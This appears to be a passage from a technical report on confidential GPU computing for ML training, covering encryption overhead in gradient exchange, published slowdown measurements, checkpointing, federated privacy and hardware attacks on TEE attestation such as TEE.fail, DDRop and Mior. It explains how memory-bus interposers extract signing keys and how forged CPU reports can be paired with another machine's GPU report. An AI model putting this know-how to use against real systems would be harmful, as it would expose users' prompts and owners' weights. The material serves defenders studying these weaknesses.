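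| Step | GPU 1 to GPU 2 | GPU 2 to GPU 3 | GPU 3 to GPU 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First entry: 1, becomes 5 | Second entry: 5, becomes 13 | Third entry: 9, becomes 12 |
| 2 | Third entry: 12, becomes 18 | First entry: 5, becomes 12 | Second entry: 13, becomes 15 |
| 3 | Second total: 15 | Third total: 18 | First total: 12 |
| 4 | First total: 12 | Second total: 15 | Third total: 18 |

With N GPUs, each of the two phases takes N − 1 steps, for a total of 2(N − 1). In a real network, each "entry" is a block of millions of numbers.

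If the links are untrusted, the sender of each of the twelve messages in the table has to encrypt the block and compute an authentication tag, and the receiver has to check the tag and decrypt the block. GPU 2 can't add its 4 to an encrypted 1, so it has to decrypt the message and then encrypt the new sum, 5, before passing it on. In step 4, GPU 1 only forwards the total, 12, but it still has to encrypt it again because each pair of GPUs uses a different key.

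Each GPU therefore encrypts once and decrypts once per step, so it performs 4(N − 1) operations per all-reduce. That is 8 per GPU with three GPUs, 12 with four and 28 with eight.

### The emulated system from Southern California

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2025) reports the highest published figures. Across six networks, a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption as without it. It took 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, and the lowest of the six results was 3.29 times. The average must be geometric, because the arithmetic mean would be at least 9.7 even if the other five results were all 3.29.

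GPT-2 XL slowed down the most because of how PyTorch, the training software, sends gradients. The backward pass produces the last layer's gradients first. PyTorch collects gradients in bundles and starts an all-reduce as soon as one is full, while the GPU is still working on earlier layers. Without encryption, nearly all the communication happens during this computation. But GPT-2 XL fills about 140 bundles per step, compared with five for the image network ResNet-50, so each of four GPUs performs about 1,700 cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL also left so little free memory that each GPU trained on only one example at a time. The gradients are the same size however many examples there are, so there was very little computation relative to the encryption.

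Making the bundles larger fixed this. Lee and colleagues varied PyTorch's bundle-size setting for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs. The last column is the number of transfers multiplied by the overhead per transfer.

| Setting | Bundle size | Transfers per step | Relative cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
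| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

A GPU can encrypt many parts of a large message in parallel, so the time a transfer takes at first grows much more slowly than its size. At 800 MB the GPU has no spare capacity left. Larger bundles also delay the start of communication, but this matters little with encryption on, because communication then overlaps little with computation. With the bundle size set to 400 MB, protection made a step take 1.62 times as long on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

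The direction of this result is convincing, but the numbers are inconsistent. Nine bundles of 430 MB hold only 3.9 GB of the roughly 6 GB of gradients, so the number of transfers may have been nearer 14. The paper also reports that the larger bundles made training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast, but going from 41.6 to 3.03 would be a 13.7-fold improvement.

The main reason for caution about these measurements is that the researchers emulated the encryption between GPUs. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine (CVM), so the researchers wrote their own AES-GCM programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary cores. GPUs are poorly suited to computing an authentication tag, which is a serial process, so the researchers had to split each message into many separately authenticated pieces.

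For the two image networks, the emulated training times were within 16% and 13% of those on a real H100 in confidential mode. For the language models, they differed by 1.3% on average. But this comparison used a single GPU, which exchanges no gradients, so it covered only the traffic with the CPU and not the gradient encryption that caused the slowdown.

The emulation encrypted the links between GPUs in software, which no NVIDIA data-centre GPU does. Hopper leaves these links unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts them with dedicated hardware. The study is best read as a warning about how much software encryption would slow training.

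One of its smaller experiments found a slowdown much closer to the later measurements. It trained GPT-2 XL on two GPUs with *fully sharded data parallelism*, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the other parts when it needs them. Each step involved only five exchanges, and encryption made the step 21% longer. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller slowdown to smaller exchanges, but sharding normally moves more data in total than an all-reduce of the gradients, so the small number of exchanges is probably the better explanation.

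### Measurements on real confidential GPUs

Two companies that sell confidential computing published measurements of real systems in June 2026. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's own models on eight B200s. Verma and Drean fine-tuned public models on eight H200s and eight B300s, both by updating all the weights and by using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They reported throughput losses of 18 to 32%. The table converts these losses into step times to make the two sets of results comparable.

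| Source | GPUs | Training | Step time relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model, 8-bit | 1.24× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 1.11× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48× |
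| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42× |

Asad and Grunseid summarize their results as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run. They explain that run by saying that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication becomes a larger part of it, but without protection their 8-bit step took longer than their 16-bit step (14.5 seconds compared with 13.95). One possible cause is that this 8-bit method rescales numbers according to the largest values seen earlier, and the GPUs may have to exchange those values in many small messages. 16-bit training was the better choice on this system.

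They attribute the whole cost to encrypted communication between GPUs, but don't break down the step time. Judging by their earlier bandwidth test, encryption makes an all-reduce take about 19% longer. At that rate, encryption would add 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit step only if the GPUs spent about 10 of its 13.95 seconds waiting for such exchanges. That is possible because the model used tensor parallelism, so the GPUs also had to exchange activations in every layer, but other delays may have contributed.

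In Verma and Drean's tests, training all the weights on the H200s took 22% longer in confidential mode, not much less than on the B300s, even though the H200s send gradients to each other in plaintext. Encryption therefore can't fully explain the slowdown, and H200 users get weaker protection for a similar loss of speed. The two systems trained different models, so the results don't show which generation is more efficient.

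The LoRA results also point to fixed delays. LoRA slowed down more than full training, even though it has far fewer gradients to exchange. If encrypting gradients were the main cause of the slowdown, LoRA should have slowed down less. Verma and Drean attribute the larger slowdown to LoRA doing less arithmetic per step, while the CPU still has to launch the work and coordinate the GPUs.

A rough calculation supports this. Full training does three large multiplications per weight matrix, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA does about two of the three because it doesn't need the gradient of the original matrix. If confidential mode adds the same delay to both kinds of step, the delay is 1.5 times as large relative to LoRA's shorter step. For Llama, full training lost 21.0% of its throughput, which predicts a 28.5% loss for LoRA, and the measured loss was 29.7%. For Gemma,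 the predicted LoRA loss is about 25%, but the measured loss was 32.3%, so the delay was not the same in every case.

The two companies also used different software. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, and Verma and Drean used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel. A 14-second step contains a lot of computation, so a fixed delay matters less. Verma and Drean made only one run in each mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. For a single eight-GPU machine, 10 to 50% more time per step is a reasonable planning range, with LoRA near the upper end.

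### Training across several machines

Training the largest models takes many machines, but there seem to be no public measurements of multi-machine training in confidential mode. Both companies tested on only one machine, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly exclude transfers between machines from their tests.

There is good reason to expect higher overhead. On ordinary servers, a network card can use *GPUDirect RDMA* to read GPU memory directly. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), this avoids copying the data through the CPU's memory. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the technique as unsupported in confidential mode.

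Data sent between GPUs on different machines must instead pass through both machines' CVMs. The first GPU encrypts the data for its CVM, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the network. The second machine's CVM decrypts them and encrypts them for its own GPU, which decrypts them a final time. Each message is therefore encrypted three times and decrypted three times, and four of these six operations run on a CPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck.

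A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. If two machines with eight GPUs each combine their gradients and every GPU handles an eighth, each GPU has to send 17.5 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB per second between a confidential GPU and its CPU. At that rate, the data would take about 1.75 seconds to leave the GPU. Some of this transfer could overlap with computation, but the network and the second CVM would add more time.

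NVIDIA's newer hardware may avoid part of the problem, because the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack could train together over NVLink without using the ordinary network. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, presented a "multi-node solution" for these systems at a conference in June. Their abstract covers how to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system and how to prevent an attacker from substituting a component, but it gives no training speeds.

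Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* repeats NVIDIA's claim that it can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. Fast encryption doesn't remove the detour through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid point out that trusted I/O could remove it if both the GPU and the network card supported it, because the card could then join the protected system and read GPU memory directly.

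### Checkpoints and restarts

A long training run regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and other values it needs to resume. A confidential run has to encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the CVM. It also has to detect whether the host later supplies an old checkpoint instead of the latest one, since an old copy would still decrypt correctly. *CVM-Store* (2026) proposes a secure storage system for CVMs. Neither of the two companies measured how much saving checkpoints slows training.

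They also did not measure recovery from a failure, which is slower in confidential mode. If the driver shuts down, the keys it shares with the GPU are lost, and the GPU cannot start a new session until a reset erases its memory. NVIDIA's guide recommends a setting that keeps the driver running when no program is using the GPU. After a reset, the CVM has to attest the GPU again and copy the checkpoint back over the slow encrypted path.

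Long runs have a further problem in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, doesn't support the key replacement that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. If the message numbers run out, the program crashes, and the customer has to restart the CVM to get new keys. In the notes, NVIDIA doesn't specify how much traffic would use up the numbers.

### What data owners can learn from each other

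Several hospitals might want to train a model together without showing each other their records. Confidential GPUs can hide them from the host, but the participants may still learn something about each other's records from the gradients or the finished model.

A linear layer's gradient, xᵀδ, contains the input x as a factor. If x = (3, 5) and the error δ = (2, −1), the gradient is [[6, −3], [10, −5]]. Both columns are multiples of (3, 5), so anyone who sees the gradient can work out the input except for its scale. With a larger batch, the gradient sums many such products, which makes individual examples harder to separate.

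Summing the hospitals' gradients helps hide each one only if there are enough hospitals. In the all-reduce example, a participant who contributed (1, 2, 3) and sees the total (12, 15, 18) can subtract to get (11, 13, 15), the sum of the other two. With two participants, each could calculate the other's gradient exactly. Sharing the updated weights after every step can reveal as much, since the simplest update changes the weights by a multiple of the total gradient.

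A TEE can prevent this if all participants attest the same training program and the program does not release the gradients and intermediate weights. NVIDIA FLARE's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes such a system, which keeps each participant's data in a CVM at the participant's own site. The CVMs disable logins, and the model's owner checks each CVM before sending it the model. The system also encrypts checkpoints and intermediate results.

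The finished model is harder to control, because the participants are supposed to receive it and could try to extract other hospitals' records from it. Differential privacy can reduce that risk, usually with some loss of accuracy. The participants could build differential privacy into the training program and use attestation to confirm that this is the program running.

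## TEE.fail: a physical attack on the processor that vouches for the GPU

A remote user reaches a confidential GPU only through the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which decrypts the prompt and checks the GPU's attestation report. If an operator could swap the CVM for an ordinary virtual machine without the user noticing, they could read every prompt before it reached the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in CVMs, therefore calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" of a machine with a confidential GPU.

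The user's only evidence that the CVM is real is a report signed by the CPU, and anyone who steals a signing key can forge that report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys by monitoring a server's memory traffic (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Why the memory encryption leaks

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, exploits the *deterministic* memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. The toy table below compares deterministic encryption with encryption that mixes a new number into every write.

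| Write | Address | Data | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a new number each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 7C | 19 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | E1 | B4 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | 7C | 62 |
| 4 | 800 | 0 | 4D | 0F |

An observer without the key sees 7C return in the third write and knows that address 500 again holds its original value. If they already knew that value was 0, they know it is 0 again. When the data can take only a few values, the observer can gradually build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts into data. The ciphertexts in the last column never repeat, so the observer learns nothing by comparing them.

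A dictionary of ciphertexts would rarely help an attacker recover a prompt, because a prompt has so many possible contents. Digital signatures are more vulnerable. The signing program prepares a short table of numbers, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret. Each entry has its own recognizable ciphertext, so an attacker watching the memory bus can see the order of the lookups. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

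Intel's earlier SGX for desktop processors didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption in the server version to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### A forged CPU report

The researchers recorded the traffic with an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. It worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a cloud operator already has.

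Intel's attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a certification key held by one Intel-signed enclave. The team extracted this key from a server with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. They could then use a computer with no TEE to sign a report for any CVM. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that one forged report contained nonsensical software hashes and still passed as "UpToDate". According to the post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

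On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL library running inside a CVM. AMD had added a feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory bus can still read it. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key, which prevents timing attacks but does not keep ciphertexts from repeating.

Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs on SGX, and extracted a private key from an enclave without forging a report. The enclave used that key for a Diffie-Hellman exchange. A CVM and a confidential GPU agree on their shared keys by the same general method, so a similar attack might, in principle, expose the traffic between them.

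### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The GPU attack targeted dstack, software from Phala that runs containers in TDX virtual machines. The researchers forged the CPU's report and presented it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Both reports passed verification because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular CVM. The researchers then ran a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, both without any TEE protection.

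A remote user would have seen every check succeed, even though the researchers hadn't broken the GPU or stolen NVIDIA's keys. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the attestation result, including the driver version, whether the firmware measurements match and whether the report contains the right random number.

| What the user checks | Result | What has actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU's report | Valid, up to date | The operator signed it with a stolen key |
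| Hash of the CVM's software | Expected value | The operator copied the value into the report |
| GPU's signature and firmware | Genuine and correct | The GPU is in another computer |
| Random number in the GPU's report | Correct | The operator forwarded it to that computer |

The user would then encrypt a prompt with a key from the forged report, and the operator would decrypt it. A model owner's key service would likewise send the operator the key that decrypts the weights. The forged report doesn't give the operator access to CVMs already running on other machines, so the operator gets only the secrets sent to the fake one.

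Two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail used similar devices on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the memory traffic, and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging SGX reports. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with memory access. According to Intel (2025), its device makes different addresses lead to the same memory, which let the researchers read and change SGX-protected data. KU Leuven puts the device's cost at less than 50 euros. TEE.fail mattered more for GPUs because it worked on the DDR5 servers that run Intel's TDX.

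### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption, so existing processors will stay vulnerable.

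Some academic designs adopt the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large models and how they run, does not try to defend against devices on the memory bus or physically swapped GPUs.

NVIDIA's threat model covers devices on the CPU's memory bus. Only the CPU makers could defend against such devices, so the replies from Intel and AMD leave a gap in that model.

The CPU makers' answer is also hard to reconcile with how they describe their products. In its TDX white paper, Intel says that customers can exclude the "operators of the cloud platform" from the trusted computing base, and that TDX protects against "many hardware-based attacks". The word "many" allows for exceptions, but operators own the servers and can open them, so a customer could reasonably take the first promise to cover physical attacks by an operator. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made this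 objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The Ritual developer defends relying on the data centre's physical security. At a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get past guards and biometric locks, install the device on a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. A secret government order to the company would attract less notice. On this view, confidential computing still protects against a hacked hypervisor or an administrator working remotely, as long as the customer trusts the company to guard its buildings.

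That argument fails when the machine is on the premises of the person it is meant to keep out. Companies sell confidential GPUs to protect a model's weights from the customer who hosts them, and that customer has plenty of time to open the server. If the model is valuable, having to spend $1,000 won't stop them. A contract or a sealed cabinet might deter the customer, but then the protection no longer comes from the processor alone.

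### Binding the GPU's report to the CPU's

An obvious fix is to bind the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report in a field of the CPU's report that the CVM can fill, and the CPU signs everything together. Intel's online verification service can also check both reports in one procedure, according to documentation updated in June (Intel, 2026). But checking them together doesn't by itself prove that they come from the same machine.

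Putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's helps only while the CPU's key is secret. An operator with a stolen key can sign a CPU report around any GPU report, including one from another computer. It would be better if the GPU also signed the identity of the CVM it was connected to, much as Graviton's GPU report contains a hash of the application's public key. This could stop an operator from combining reports that don't belong together. But an operator with the stolen key could still connect a genuine GPU to a fake CVM and read whatever passed between them, because the key can be used to sign a false CPU report for that CVM.

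Attestation evidence also has to be tied to the user's connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A confidential GPU behind the TEE wouldn't prevent the attack, because the flaw is in the connection to the TEE.

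### Proving where the machine stands

If the processor can't resist someone who opens the server, a user at least needs to know who could open it, and attestation doesn't show this. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a CPU's attestation report shows what software is running but not where. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about NVIDIA's GPU reports.

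Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare two remedies. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a cloud company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. The CPU includes the machine's identifier in every report, and the user checks that it matches the one in the statement. A report from a server in someone's home would have no such endorsement. The other remedy, called Data Center Execution Assurance in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), links the CVM's report to evidence from a separate security chip in the same server. It takes more work to deploy but can also check the hypervisor.

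Both methods rely on the cloud company's records and guards, so they don't protect a customer from the company itself. If someone took an endorsed machine out of the building, its reports would remain acceptable until the endorsement expired or the company updated its inventory. After a suspected theft, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

Neither method was in general use when the Ritual developer reviewed them in 2026. Intel had published its specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft's Azure already signed evidence that a CVM was running in its cloud. Google's ordinary CVMs had no such signature, though Google was reportedly working on one. An industry project, also called Proof of Cloud, relied on people to verify individual machines, which is hard on a large scale. Some services accept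 only CPUs on a list of machines known to be in secure places. This is practical for a company with a few servers, but it also depends on the people who keep the list and guard the machines.

### Memory that detects old data

Encrypting each write with a new number would remove the repetitions that TEE.fail exploits, but Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research. The processor must also detect when someone changes the memory or restores an old version of it. Protection against old versions is called *freshness*.

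In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) present an interposer, with parts costing $159, that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory. If the processor overwrites a page of old data with zeros and the device drops that write, the old data remain, and the processor later decrypts them without detecting the error.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to gain access to protected memory. They could switch a victim's CVM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor read its data without changing the CVM's attestation status. They could also give their own CVM the software hash of a trusted one. A stronger TDX mode with cryptographic integrity checks would stop the debug-mode attack but not the forged hash.

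The device runs at the memory's full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. This makes physical controls harder to rely on, since one brief visit by a technician may be enough. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

The attacks were demonstrated on CPUs, but they also affect confidential GPUs. A CVM in debug mode exposes the prompts and keys in its memory, and one with a forged hash can obtain a model's decryption key even if its GPU is genuine.

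### Attacks that need no device

A software attack on the CVM is a more immediate threat to cloud customers, because the operator never has to open the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026), disclosed in September, breaks AMD's SEV-SNP in software, so AMD can't dismiss it as an out-of-scope physical attack. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records who owns each page of memory. Mior diverts the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device, so the startup checks pass although the real table was never ready. The hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory or forge its attestation report. Prompts and keys in the CVM would be exposed even if the GPU was in confidential mode.

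Researchers have also attacked GPU memory. *Rowhammer* attacks access some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence, but Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a new attack called GPUThor casts doubt on that advice for workstation GPUs. This does not show that confidential mode on data-centre GPUs has been broken. Such an attack would also be harder there, because a GPU in confidential mode serves only one CVM at a time, and the attacker would first need to run a program inside it.
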